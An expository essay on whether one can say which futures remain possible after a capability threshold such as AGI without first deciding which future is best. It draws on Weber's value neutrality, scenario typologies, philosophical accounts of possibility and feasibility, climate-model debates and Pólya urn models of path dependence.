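# Can we say which futures remain possible after a capability threshold without first deciding what the future should be?

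## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A capability threshold is a level of technological ability at which some outcomes become attainable or unattainable. Forecasters, planners and scenario writers often make claims about which futures remain possible after such a threshold. Much recent writing on thresholds concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but similar claims appear in energy planning, military strategy and business. Some who make these claims say they take no view on which futures would be good. Whether they can separate the two questions is a version of a dispute in the philosophy of social science that is more than a century old.

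Suppose a foundation asks an analyst which forms of government could still arise after AGI. She identifies four: elected governments much like today's, rule by a single party, rule by one person whose officials and soldiers are machines, and a world federation. She offers no opinion on which would be best. A critic on the foundation's board replies that she can't have answered the question, because nobody can say which forms of government remain possible until they know which are worth having. There are endless ways to run a country, the critic points out, and somebody chose to list these four.

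The critic has a point, because someone had to choose what to put on the list. But the objection could mean several things, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Descriptions, norms, forecasts and scenarios

A descriptive claim is about what is, will be or could be the case, while a normative claim is about what is good or what ought to be done. "Elections could survive AGI" is descriptive and "elections ought to survive AGI" is normative. Neither follows from the other, so someone could believe that elections will survive and still regret it.

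Some sentences look normative but are descriptive. "Most Swedes would hate to live under one-party rule" is a claim about what people value, and a survey could show it to be false. "A country that wants to keep elections must keep its army loyal to parliament" mentions a want, but it is a claim about cause and effect that even someone who despises elections could check. Conversely, words like "stable" or "legitimate" seem descriptive but often imply approval, so if the analyst writes that AGI leaves room for legitimate government, the critic is right to ask what she means.

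An analyst can produce a forecast or a scenario. A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely it is. The encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes Eric Jantsch's 1967 definition of a forecast as a statement of probability made with fairly high confidence. A scenario is a weaker claim. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 405 passages containing the words "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", removed those that defined nothing, and counted the words in the remaining 77 definitions. Their composite definition of a scenario is a story about a possible and plausible future that belongs to a set of meaningfully different stories.

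"Possible" occurs 26 times in those definitions and "plausible" 19 times, while the 26 most common terms include no word of approval such as "desirable" or "preferred". These counts give only limited support for separating what is possible from what is preferred, because the sample leans heavily on Intuitive Logics, a school of scenario planning that treats plausibility as its measure of rigour. A French school builds its scenarios around preferred futures, and a sample of its definitions would probably have given different results. The composite definition also requires somebody to judge which differences between scenarios are meaningful.

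### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futures studies has long sorted futures into possible, probable and preferable. Voros (2017) calls these the three main classes that futurists discuss, and the earliest source he cites for them is Amara's *The Futures Field* (1974). In *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, Hughes (2011) compared thirteen classifications of scenario methods and found that several used the contrast between possible and preferable futures as a main axis. Writers label the possible side "exploratory" or "descriptive" and the preferable side "normative".

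The split goes back to two places where people began writing scenarios after the Second World War. One was RAND, a research organisation founded in 1946 to work for the US Air Force. Its staff had to think about Soviet strategy and other matters that the Air Force did not control, so they asked what could happen. The best known of them, Herman Kahn, wrote detailed scenarios of nuclear war, though he did not want one to happen. He argued that studying such outcomes could help more people survive a war and help governments avoid one.

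The other place was France, where Gaston Berger founded a centre for the study of the future in 1957 and his successor Pierre Massé used its methods in the national plan for 1960 to 1965. The client there was a government planning its own country. Massé wrote that the aim was less to foresee a probable future than to prepare one that people hoped for. As Hughes tells it, the two traditions differed in how much the user of the scenarios could control. That seems a better explanation than any difference over philosophy, because a planner who can change the outcome soon has to ask which outcome to aim for.

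How the classes fit together matters for the critic's objection. Probable futures are a subset of possible ones, but preferable futures are not a subset of probable ones, since people can want unlikely things. *Time and Possibility*, a blog post from the University of Turku, requires a desirable future to be a possible one as well, because otherwise it is only a utopia. Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat drew the lines a little differently in 1996, according to Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The Field of Scenarios*. They counted as possible everything that people can imagine, as realizable whatever remains once constraints come in, and as desirable whatever meets someone's interests and values, and they noted that some desirable futures are not realizable. ("Possible" clearly has more than one meaning here.)

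On either scheme, a person can work out whether a future is possible without asking whether anyone wants it. Any dependence runs the other way, because the Turku definition requires checking that a future is possible before calling it desirable. The critic has the order backwards, at least as far as definitions go, but may have been talking about how people actually do the work, which definitions don't settle.

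### The questions a scenario can answer

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) has the most useful classification for placing the analyst's question. It sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target somebody has already set. The three types are called predictive, explorative and normative, and each has two subtypes. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to the foundation's case.

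| Category | Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | Which form of government will most countries have twenty years after AGI? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | Which form will a country have if it automates its army first? |
| Explorative | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | Which forms could arise abroad, whatever the foundation does? |
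| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | Which forms could arise if the foundation gets automated soldiers banned? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | How could elections continue under present constitutions? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the present structure blocks the change? | How could a world federation form while states refuse to give up power? |

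The foundation asked an explorative question. Only the normative rows require a target at the outset, and writers of transforming scenarios mostly use backcasting, working backwards from the target to the present. Even in those rows, the method only requires somebody to name a goal. The goal doesn't have to be good, and the analyst doesn't have to share it. Someone who loathes one-party rule might have excellent reasons to work out how a ruling party would hold on to power after AGI, and can still do so.

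Actual studies do not always fit one category in the table. Börjeson and colleagues accept that one study can contain several types. Van Notten and colleagues (2003), whose scale for the inclusion of norms runs from "descriptive" to "normative", also found hybrids common in practice. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to mix all three modes, and cite the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example. This mixing supports the critic less than it might seem. A buyer can use the measurements in a surveyor's report and ignore its recommendation to buy the house. The critic's case would be stronger if the descriptive part contained a value judgement that nobody could remove.

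The most widely reported recipe for explorative scenarios comes from Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*, and Goeminne and Mutombo summarise it in five steps. The scenario team asks what the users' central concerns are, looks for the forces that bear most on those concerns, and separates the forces that seem settled from the uncertain ones. It then ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty to find two or three that will shape the scenarios, and writes the stories. The users' concerns therefore enter at the first step and again whenever the team asks what is important. The procedure requires someone to judge what is worth knowing about, but not which future would be best.

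### Weber on what science can tell people

In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Max Weber argued that people can learn from an empirical science what they can do, but never what they should do. Weber was a German social theorist whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) ranks with Marx and Durkheim as an architect of modern social science. He had just become co-editor of a social science journal, the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft*, which had always published criticism of legislation as well as facts, and he needed to explain how a scientific journal could do both.

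For Weber, science can show whether a given means suits a given end and how likely it is to succeed. It can show that a goal makes no sense in present conditions. It can trace the other effects of the means, and so show people which other things they value they would have to give up to reach the goal. It can also test whether a person's ideals are consistent with one another. If a world federation after AGI would require every army to accept a single command, the analyst can say so, and can add that no member could then leave by force. The board decides whether that is too much to give up. Weber also placed the analyst's kind of question within science. He listed the tasks of a science of society in order: find the regularities, analyse the present configuration, trace its history, and then, as a "conceivable fourth task", predict possible future constellations.

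Critics of separation like one passage in the same essay best. Social life is infinitely detailed, and Weber held that a scholar could not exhaustively describe even a single act of exchange. Scholars use their values to pick out a finite part as worth knowing. He concluded that no analysis of culture is "objective" in the sense of being free of any special viewpoint. Weber took this idea, called value-relevance, from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, according to the encyclopedia entry *Social Science, Value Free*.

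Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends Weber by pairing value-relevance with a second principle, value neutrality. He argues that social scientists came to reject Weber's position mostly because of misconceptions, such as the idea that neutrality means research without any values. Neutrality requires research to aim at factual knowledge and not to present a judgment of good or bad as if the research had proved it. Researchers must still be committed to values like truth, which the rule does not cover. Relevance concerns the choice of topic. His example is the level of poverty or social mobility in some place. People from many political standpoints, though not all, care about these figures and draw opposite conclusions from them, but the figures don't change with the reader's politics. Researchers need not hold the values that make the topic interesting.

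Weber used his own journal as an example. Most of its regular contributors wanted to protect workers' physical well-being and increase their share of the culture's goods, and he admitted that this had given the journal a certain character. Yet he wanted political opponents to be able to publish in it and dispute its findings on scientific grounds. Kahn likewise chose nuclear war as the subject of his scenarios because it would be terrible, but a Soviet general could still have checked his reasoning about how a crisis escalates.

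*Max Weber and the Unity of Normative and Empirical Theory* reads Weber differently, and uses his own account to challenge the separation of normative and empirical theory. If all specifically social concepts come from the researcher's commitments, it argues, then neither those concepts nor the line between the two kinds of theory can be objectively valid. "Form of government" would be such a concept. But the article also grants that Weber thought social knowledge could be objectively valid despite this, and that seems right for the analyst's case. Her interest in whether people can vote out their rulers may come from her politics. Once she has said what counts as voting them out, whether that could still happen after AGI depends on armies, machines and laws, not on her politics.

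### Three strengths of "deciding"

"Deciding what the future should be" has a strong, a middle and a weak sense. In the strong sense, it means settling on an ideal future. In the middle sense, it means ranking some futures above others. This takes much less, since a person can rank plenty above famine with no idea of what a perfect world would look like. In the weak sense, it means judging which features of a future matter enough to describe. The strong sense implies the other two, because choosing an ideal means ranking it above other futures on the basis of some features. Neither of the others implies the strong sense.

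The analyst doesn't need an ideal, and she doesn't seem to need a ranking either. Suppose a second analyst has the opposite politics. He thinks elections are a mistake and would welcome a competent autocrat, but he agrees with her that what matters about a government is who can remove it and how much territory it covers. That agreement is plausible, since a would-be autocrat cares at least as much as most people whether anyone will be able to remove him. Given the same evidence, the second analyst can write the same four entries.

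A third analyst might share the first analyst's politics completely but think that what matters about a state is whether it has an official religion. Her list would be different, with established churches and secular states on it, and might be just as accurate. The list changed when the view of what matters changed, but not when the ranking was reversed. So the first analyst needed the weak kind of deciding and, at least in drawing up her categories, neither of the others. A ranking could still affect her work elsewhere, for instance when she decides how much evidence is enough to remove a form of government from the list.

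The main reason to separate the two questions is that people with different aims can then use the same description. Suppose the board has a libertarian and a socialist on it. They will never agree on the best form of government, so if the description had to wait until they did, nobody would write it. With a common list of possible futures, they can find out whether they disagree about facts or about aims. Weber held that a sound proof in social science should convince even a reader from a distant culture who has no feeling for the ideals involved. Separation also protects against wishful thinking. Weber had seen colleagues interpret plain causal connections differently depending on whether the result helped their cause, and an analyst who starts by choosing her ideal has a motive to find that it is still open. Hammersley argues that aiming at value conclusions makes distortion more likely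 but not certain, and that a commitment to neutrality does not guarantee an unbiased study.

The case for entanglement is that someone's values determined what went on the map. Suppose a board is given four forms of government as "the options". If the analyst never considered the self-government of small peoples inside larger states, her list will not cover whether it could continue after AGI. A board that plans from the list will do nothing to protect it, even though every line of the list is true. The omissions may not be random either. Goeminne and Mutombo repeat a complaint by van Notten and colleagues that many exercises presented as exploring alternative futures produce only marginally unconventional ones, and a critic could fairly suspect that the people who pay for scenarios find it easy to imagine the present arrangement continuing. The libertarian and the socialist can use the common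 map because both happen to care who can remove a government. A board member whose main worry is whether the Church will keep its schools would have to commission a different map.

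## What it means for a future to be possible

One of the analyst's four entries was a world federation. Suppose a board member asks her whether such a federation could last for a million years. "Yes", "no" and "nobody knows" might each be correct, depending on what "could" means. Some meanings also let the analyst's own values influence the answer more than others do.

### Kinds of possibility

A future is logically possible if its description doesn't contradict itself. A world government that lasts a million years is logically possible, but one that shares the planet with an independent rival is not, because it wouldn't govern the whole world. Almost every future a board might ask about passes this test, so the board learns very little when one does.

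Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. *Empiricist possibility*, by the philosopher John Norton, gives the example that, according to current theory, a massive enough star can collapse into a black hole, but nobody who has crossed the event horizon can get out again. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that physical possibility as philosophers usually understand it is a special case of Norton's logical possibility. In effect, someone adds the laws to a description of a situation and checks for contradictions. No known law stops a government from lasting a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for much longer than that. But the laws do rule out a government that sends same-day orders to officials in other solar systems.

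Something is technologically possible if people could do it with a stated set of tools. Every government so far has depended on officials who die and successors who change their minds. Nobody knows how to make such a government last a million years, which is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed (about 300,000 years). If the tools include machines that copy themselves and keep following the same instructions, a state that lasts that long might be possible. A capability threshold can change what is possible only at this level or below, since AGI would not change logic or physics.

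In the usual definition, a future is epistemically possible if it is consistent with what people know, so a discovery can rule it out. In *Modeling the Possible*, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues contrast this with objective possibility, which concerns how the world itself could be. Forecasters need the objective kind called real possibility, which a development has if the actual state of the world at a given time leaves it open. Paul Teller, in a chapter of the same book, calls this "actual possibility" and defines it as whatever past events have not excluded.

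Suppose a comet is already on course to sterilise the Earth in 400,000 years, and nobody has noticed it or will ever be able to deflect it. A million-year government on Earth would then be epistemically possible but not really possible. The board presumably wants to hear about real possibility, but the analyst can check it only against what people know, as the philosopher Gregor Betz points out in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016). To call a future really possible, she has to claim that it fits what people know and that this knowledge includes everything relevant, which no analyst can justifiably claim about the next million years. To deny that it is really possible, she has to claim that it conflicts with what people know and that this knowledge is correct.

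### Feasibility, plausibility and probability

People often say "feasible" or "likely" when they mean "possible", but the three words have different meanings. A feasible outcome is one that some actor could achieve by trying. An outcome can be possible without being feasible. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), Betz gives the example that the number of sun-like stars in the galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it even. A feasible outcome can also be very unlikely. Britain could switch to driving on the right within a few years if it tried, but it almost certainly won't.

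"Plausible" has no agreed definition, but in practice it seems to mean that a future is possible and that there is enough evidence to take it seriously. Defenders of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against serious harms without waiting for full proof, still debate how much evidence is enough. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) requires a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, however terrible the harm would be. He thinks fears about the health effects of 5G phone masts fall short of that minimum. Above it, he accepts less evidence for graver harms. On his account, then, a judgement about how bad a harm would be affects when people should act, but not whether the harm is a real possibility.

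Judging how probable an outcome is requires the most knowledge. Joe Roussos, in his chapter of *Modeling the Possible*, notes that anyone who can say how probable an outcome is can also say whether it is possible, but not the other way round. Suppose the world government has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting a million years is then (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. If *p* is one in ten thousand, which would make the government far more stable than any state in history, that chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *p* has to be about one in 1.4 million.

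A constant *p* is surely wrong, since a government might get better at surviving as it ages. But no government has lasted a million years, so nobody has data on how *p* changes in states that old. An analyst can say that a million-year government is possible in several senses but can't give a defensible estimate of its probability.

### Supporting a claim that something is possible

Hirvonen, Koskinen and Pättiniemi (2021), in *Modal inferences in science*, identify two ways in which scientists support such claims. The first is to observe something happen, or make it happen by intervening, and infer that it can happen. The second is to hold some things fixed, such as the laws of physics, and work out what is possible relative to them. The analyst can't use the first method for a million-year government, because nobody has seen one. She has to use the second, so her answer will be only as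 reliable as the assumptions about people, machines and institutions that she holds fixed.

Evidence will often fail to settle whether a scenario is possible, so we need a rule for the undecided cases. Betz describes two candidates. Under modal inductivism, a scenario counts as possible only if someone has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge. Under modal falsificationism, every scenario counts as possible until someone rules it out.

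Inductivism makes the range of possible futures too narrow. Betz's main example is the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate models. Researchers knew at the time that those models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Anyone who treated the published range as complete would have ignored higher seas only because the models couldn't produce them. The IPCC later added upper bounds that did not come from the model projections.

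Falsificationism has the opposite problem, since a scenario can survive simply because nobody has tested it. One person can propose that a religion founded in 2300 will hold a world government together for a million years, and another that it will wreck that government within a decade. Nobody can refute either, so both go on the list, which grows whenever someone invents another scenario that can't be tested. Knuuttila and colleagues report a similar complaint from Norton about epistemic possibility in general, that it lets people derive possibilities from ignorance when they ought to say nothing.

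In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) and *What's the worst case?* (2010), Betz argues for replacing a single label with several types of possibility and reporting all of them. Some scenarios have been shown to fit current knowledge, some have been shown to conflict with it, and the rest have not been shown to do either. Scenarios in this last group could be called "possibly possible". The million-year government is currently one of them.

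This seems right to me as bookkeeping would to an accountant: it records what is known and leaves the rest open.

Betz accepts that separating proven possibilities from undecided ones makes some decision rules harder to apply. For example, to "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad", a decision-maker must identify each option's worst outcome, and the worst proven possibility may be much milder than the worst undecided one. Betz also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that drawing the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as the choice of decision rule does. An analyst who reports the groups separately at least avoids drawing that line without the board's knowledge.

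### Twelve ways to get it wrong

Betz also lists twelve fallacies that people commit with scenarios, most of them with examples from climate and energy policy.

| Fallacy | The mistaken inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Many models give this result, so it is probable. | A 2011 study of 162 global energy scenarios |
| Guru | Experts gave a probability, so it is reliable. | Expert estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide |
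| One baseline | One "business as usual" future is enough for comparing policies. | A 2010 German study on running nuclear plants for longer |
| Ceteris paribus | A policy's effect against one baseline will hold against any other. | Common practice among energy modellers |
| Reduction to extremes | A few extreme scenarios reveal what the whole range is like. | German grid planning with four scenarios |
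| Verificationist | Nobody has shown it to be possible, so it is impossible. | The IPCC's 2001 sea-level range |
| Ignoring surprise | Every known way for it to happen fails, so it can't happen. | The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider |
| Trusting the model blindly | A model produced it, so it is possible. | Climate, energy and economic models in general |
| Picking the scenario | One outcome from the range is enough to decide on. | A German minister's view of nuclear clean-up funds |
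| Certainty equivalence | The likeliest outcome can be treated as certain. | Single-figure growth forecasts in Germany |
| Necessary and sufficient conditions | Every scenario that reaches the goal includes this measure, so the goal requires it. | Cuts in energy demand in a Greenpeace scenario |
| Possibility means feasibility | The goal is reached in some scenario, so someone can reach it. | A 2011 WWF report on renewable energy |

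The minister's case is the easiest to check. Auditors estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear plants would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion, and the minister concluded that they had saved enough. That is true at the low end of the range, but at the high end they would be 39.1 billion euros short.

Betz calls an argument a fallacy when its conclusion doesn't follow, even if the conclusion is true. He thinks the Large Hadron Collider is presumably safe, for example, but the safety assessors argued this on the grounds that no consistent theory allowed a microscopic black hole to be stable and swallow the Earth. It is conceivable that such a theory exists and nobody has thought of it yet, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

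The analyst could easily make several of these mistakes. If every scenario she writes for a million-year government includes total surveillance, she may conclude that such a government needs total surveillance, when she has only failed to think of another way. A simulation wouldn't solve this problem. On Betz's view, a model result proves that something is possible only if all the model's assumptions, taken together, are consistent with current knowledge, and modellers routinely use assumptions they know to be false. He admits that this looks devastating for model-based scenario work.

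### Katzav's less demanding standard

Joel Katzav, another philosopher who works on climate models, thinks Betz asks for too much. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), he starts from real possibility. On his account, a state of affairs is really possible if nobody knows that it isn't the case and it is compatible with "the basic way things are" in the relevant domain, meaning the domain's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. Something like those circumstances and mechanisms must be able to bring the state of affairs about.

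Katzav counts a claim as epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximately captures the basic way things are in the domain. Betz instead requires consistency with everything people know. On Katzav's account, a model with some false assumptions can still help to establish a possibility.

Katzav supports this with research on Antarctica. A 2016 study by DeConto and Pollard used an ice model to argue that Antarctica might add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100, partly because tall ice cliffs could collapse one after another once the floating ice in front of them has gone. According to Katzav, scientists treat such a hypothesis as possible after showing that it is consistent with much less than everything they know. He also concludes, from research on when the current warm period between ice ages will end, that scientists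 don't accept a hypothesis as possible just because it has some evidence behind it.

He also argues for tying the two kinds of possibility together. People plan around epistemic possibilities, and their planning becomes less useful as more of it goes into things that can't happen. The imaginary comet example shows that they can't avoid this entirely, but asking for a mechanism helps.

For the million-year government, the analyst would have to describe a mechanism, such as how officials or machines would pass on the same rules for ten thousand centuries and put down every revolt. Requiring a mechanism is a better test than asking whether anyone has refuted the idea, but it is harder to apply here than in climate science, where the basic physics is well understood. *Modeling the Possible* has trouble saying what biological possibility is, because biology has few laws, if any. Political science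 has hardly more laws to work from.

### Mere possibilities or probabilities?

Betz and Katzav both favour possibilism about complex climate models, the view that model results should usually be read as possibilities without probabilities attached. Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that this can't work as a general rule. He first responds to the complaint that the models contain false assumptions by pointing out that nearly all scientific models do. Astronomers can treat planets as points with no size and still get their velocities right. Climate models going back to the 1970s have also predicted well how temperature responds to greenhouse gases.

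His second argument concerns studies of who or what caused past warming. In simplified form, scientists fit the equation

Y = Σ βᵢXᵢ + υ

where Y is the observed change, Xᵢ is the pattern that a factor such as carbon dioxide would leave, βᵢ is that factor's share of the change, and υ is the climate's internal variability. The patterns Xᵢ usually come from climate models. If models only give possibilities, Dethier argues, then the resulting shares are only possible shares, and a consistent possibilist can't use these studies to say that humans actually caused the warming. That would be an absurd result, given how well supported the finding is.

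Dethier also thinks that possibilism handles extreme outcomes badly. If model results followed a normal distribution around the truth, it would take fourteen models to get a 50% chance of at least one result from the most extreme 5%. Groups of models have often covered the extremes less well than that. A scientist who uses probabilities can correct for this known bias, but one who only lists model results as possibilities has no probabilities to adjust. He grants that probabilities can overstate what people know, but possibilism understates it, and which error is worse depends on the use.

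Katzav replied in 2025, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, that Dethier had attacked the wrong argument by focusing on the models' idealisations. Katzav's concern is that scientists usually have no reliable way to tell what a model's past successes and failures imply about its uncertain predictions, so pointing to more successes doesn't help. They have no such way because the models themselves are their main tool for making quantitative judgements about the climate.

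Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that caused past collapses. This flaw distorted the predictions substantially, but nobody could say by how much. Katzav adds that models have similar flaws in how they treat clouds and natural variability, so the worry extends beyond this example. He also rejects the argument about extremes, because he thinks probabilities represent ignorance poorly.

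Katzav's argument is stronger for the Atlantic circulation, and Dethier's for past warming, where there is plenty of data to test against. Roussos describes a compromise of sorts by the IPCC. For one high-emissions scenario, 90% of model results put warming by 2100 between 2.6 and 4.8 °C, but the panel claimed only a more than 66% chance that actual warming would fall in that range, to allow for what the models left out.

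The dispute has limited relevance for the analyst. Dethier claims only that probabilities are justified in some cases, and his best cases rest on decades of measurements. There are no records of earlier AGI thresholds or million-year governments, so his argument doesn't justify assigning probabilities to them.

### Whether "feasible" is free of values

None of the definitions so far refers to what anybody wants. Feasibility is a harder case because people use the word when arguing about what to do.

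Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith set out an influential analysis of feasibility in *Political Feasibility* (2012). In its conditional version, an outcome is feasible for an actor in a given setting if they would probably achieve it if they tried. Some constraints, such as the laws of nature, rule out an outcome altogether. Others, such as poverty or custom, only make success less likely, so one outcome can be more feasible than another. An outcome doesn't have to be good to be feasible in this sense, so even a coup can qualify.

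The analysis requires an actor, so an analyst who calls a million-year world government feasible without saying who could bring it about has left out most of the claim. It is unclear who that would be. If every state tried to form a world government, they would probably succeed, but no single state can make the others try. The founders will also be dead within a century, so they can achieve the outcome only if what they set up keeps their successors from abandoning it.

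The objection to the conditional analysis is that people often call something infeasible when they mean that its consequences would be unacceptable. Suppose a minister says that closing every coal plant by next winter is infeasible. The government could probably do it if it tried, but the power would go out and people would freeze, and the minister reasonably thinks that this is too much harm to accept. The closure is feasible under the conditional analysis, so the minister is wrong. In ordinary speech the minister is right, but the claim relies on ranking one future above another.

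The analyst could make a dangerous mistake by ruling out a future because she finds it unacceptable. Suppose a world government could last a million years only by killing everyone who might resist it. If she finds that unthinkable and removes it from her list as "not feasible", the board will have no warning that someone with fewer scruples could still do it.

### The argument over 1.5 °C

People who work on climate policy have long argued about what "possible" means. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on keeping global warming to 1.5 °C. Jim Skea, a co-chair of one of its working groups, said the laws of chemistry and physics allowed this but it would take unprecedented changes. His claim was about physical possibility and left open whether any government could make those changes.

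Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp argued in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020) that a claim of political feasibility has to specify which actions are meant, when and where they would happen, and who would carry them out. The analyst can then compare the costs of the actions with the actors' capacity to bear them. Jewell and Cherp judged that the costs exceeded the capacities in the places that mattered and that this was unlikely to change in time, though they admitted their evidence was not systematic. They complained that other writers focused on benefits and motivation and so mistook what was desirable for what was feasible.

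James Patterson and colleagues had been more hopeful in *Political feasibility of 1.5°C societal transformations* (2018). They treated social justice, including protection for people the transition would hurt, as a way to make the target politically feasible. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because whether compensating coal miners reduces resistance to closing mines is a factual question, even if the people who ask it also think miners deserve compensation.

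"Capacity to bear the cost" still covers different situations. A government might start closing coal plants, fall from power, and see its successor reopen them. The closure was infeasible for that government. Another government might be able to complete the closure but refuse because it would lose the next election. On the conditional analysis, the closure is feasible for this second government, which is merely unwilling. Both are facts about voters and politicians that a coal company and Greenpeace could agree on. The analyst's own ranking enters only if she calls the closure infeasible because *she* thinks the hardship would be too great.

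### Stating the cost limit

An analyst can answer the cost objection by stating the limit openly. For example, the analyst can say that no government could reach a target by 2050 while spending less than 3% of national income a year and keeping elections, rather than calling the target infeasible. Someone willing to spend 10% can check that claim, agree with it, and ask for another calculation. Weber thought a science could give this kind of answer.

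The reply works if the limit is something people can check. A reader can check "without power cuts of more than two hours a day" but would need the analyst's values to apply "without unacceptable hardship". Some harms are hard to turn into checkable limits, and one such as "without injustice" might lose most of its meaning if reworded. In that case the analyst can describe what would happen to people and let the board decide whether it is unjust.

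The limit also has to be stated whenever the claim is repeated. Betz uses WWF's 2011 report to show how easily it gets left out. In one place the report describes a scenario in which a nearly complete switch to renewable energy by 2050 is "technically possible". Elsewhere WWF calls a full switch a goal that "we can and must achieve". The scenario depended on many favourable assumptions, and nothing in it showed that policymakers could make them come true.

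The analyst can report what each actor could achieve at several levels of harm, including levels she finds appalling, instead of picking one limit. For the million-year government, she could say what a coalition of states could probably sustain with ordinary policing, with total surveillance, and with mass killing. She would not have to rank these, so she avoids the middle kind of deciding, though she would still have to choose which harms to list.

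## How early events narrow later outcomes

If the analyst tells the board that AGI would end some forms of government, she will often cite path dependence to explain how. A process is path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on early events that could have gone differently. For example, the first few countries to automate their armies might push every later country towards the same form of government. Mathematicians study path dependence with an urn of coloured balls. Nobody has a stake in the colours, so the urn is a good test of whether someone can say which outcomes remain possible without preferring any of them.

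### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3.

The red share settles down over many draws and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so neither colour takes over completely. In three draws, the chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds also have a chance of 1/12 each, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. After *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general result that if the urn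 starts with *a* reds and *b* blues, the long-run red share follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which is flat when the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

Suppose the first ten draws add nine reds and one blue. The urn now holds ten reds and two blues, so the long-run share of reds follows a Beta(10, 2) distribution, with density 110*x*⁹(1 − *x*) at share *x*. The chance that red ends with a majority is 1 − 12/2¹¹, or about 99.4%. The red share has a 90% chance of ending up between 64% and 97%. It could still end up below 10%, with a probability of about one in a billion.

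The final share could therefore still fall in any range between 0 and 1, however narrow, although most shares are now very unlikely. Ten draws have such a large effect only because the urn was nearly empty. If they had added nine reds and a blue to an urn with 500 balls of each colour, the chance of a red majority would have risen from 50% to only about 60%.

The urn also shows how hard it can be to identify path dependence. Pemantle proves that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many of each colour it contains, not on their order. By a theorem of de Finetti, someone could therefore produce the same statistics by picking a share at random at the start and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that bias. A person who saw only the list of colours could not tell whether the early draws had influenced the final share or only given evidence of a share fixed at the start.

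When one form of government spreads early, the analyst can't tell from a count of governments whether each adoption made the next more likely or whether that form suited most countries from the start. She would have to look at how countries influence one another.

### When the feedback gets stronger

Now suppose a capability threshold strengthens the feedback, so that the chance of adding a colour becomes proportional to the *square* of its count. With *r* reds and *b* blues, the next ball is then red with probability *r*²/(*r*² + *b*²). For ten reds and two blues, that is 100/104, or about 96%, compared with 83% under the old rule.

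This seemingly small change greatly changes the long-run outcome. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) reviews a known theorem which implies that, under the squared rule, one colour wins all but finitely many draws, so its share goes to 1 and the other colour's goes to 0.

The proof gives each colour its own clock, so that a colour with *k* balls waits a random time, averaging 1/*k*², for its next ball. The balls then arrive in the same random order as in the urn. Starting from one ball, the average total wait for infinitely many balls is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64. Each colour would therefore collect infinitely many balls in a finite time, and when the first colour does so, the other has only finitely many. Under the original rule, the waits average 1/*k*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so neither colour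 collects infinitely many balls while the other has only finitely many.

Blue can still win from two balls against ten, but its chance is only about one in 100,000. The probability that the share settles at an intermediate value is now zero, even though logic and the rules of the urn still allow a sequence that alternates red and blue forever. The share will still be between 0 and 1 after any finite number of draws.

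Losing colours keep whatever balls they have. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, calculate how many that is likely to be. They find that losers with weak feedback are more likely to have won many draws than losers with strong feedback, presumably because a colour with strong feedback that had won many draws would usually have gone on to win outright.

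Someone who hates red and someone who loves it would calculate the same probabilities in each of these results. They would both have to decide that colour was worth recording, but that is a decision only in the weak sense.

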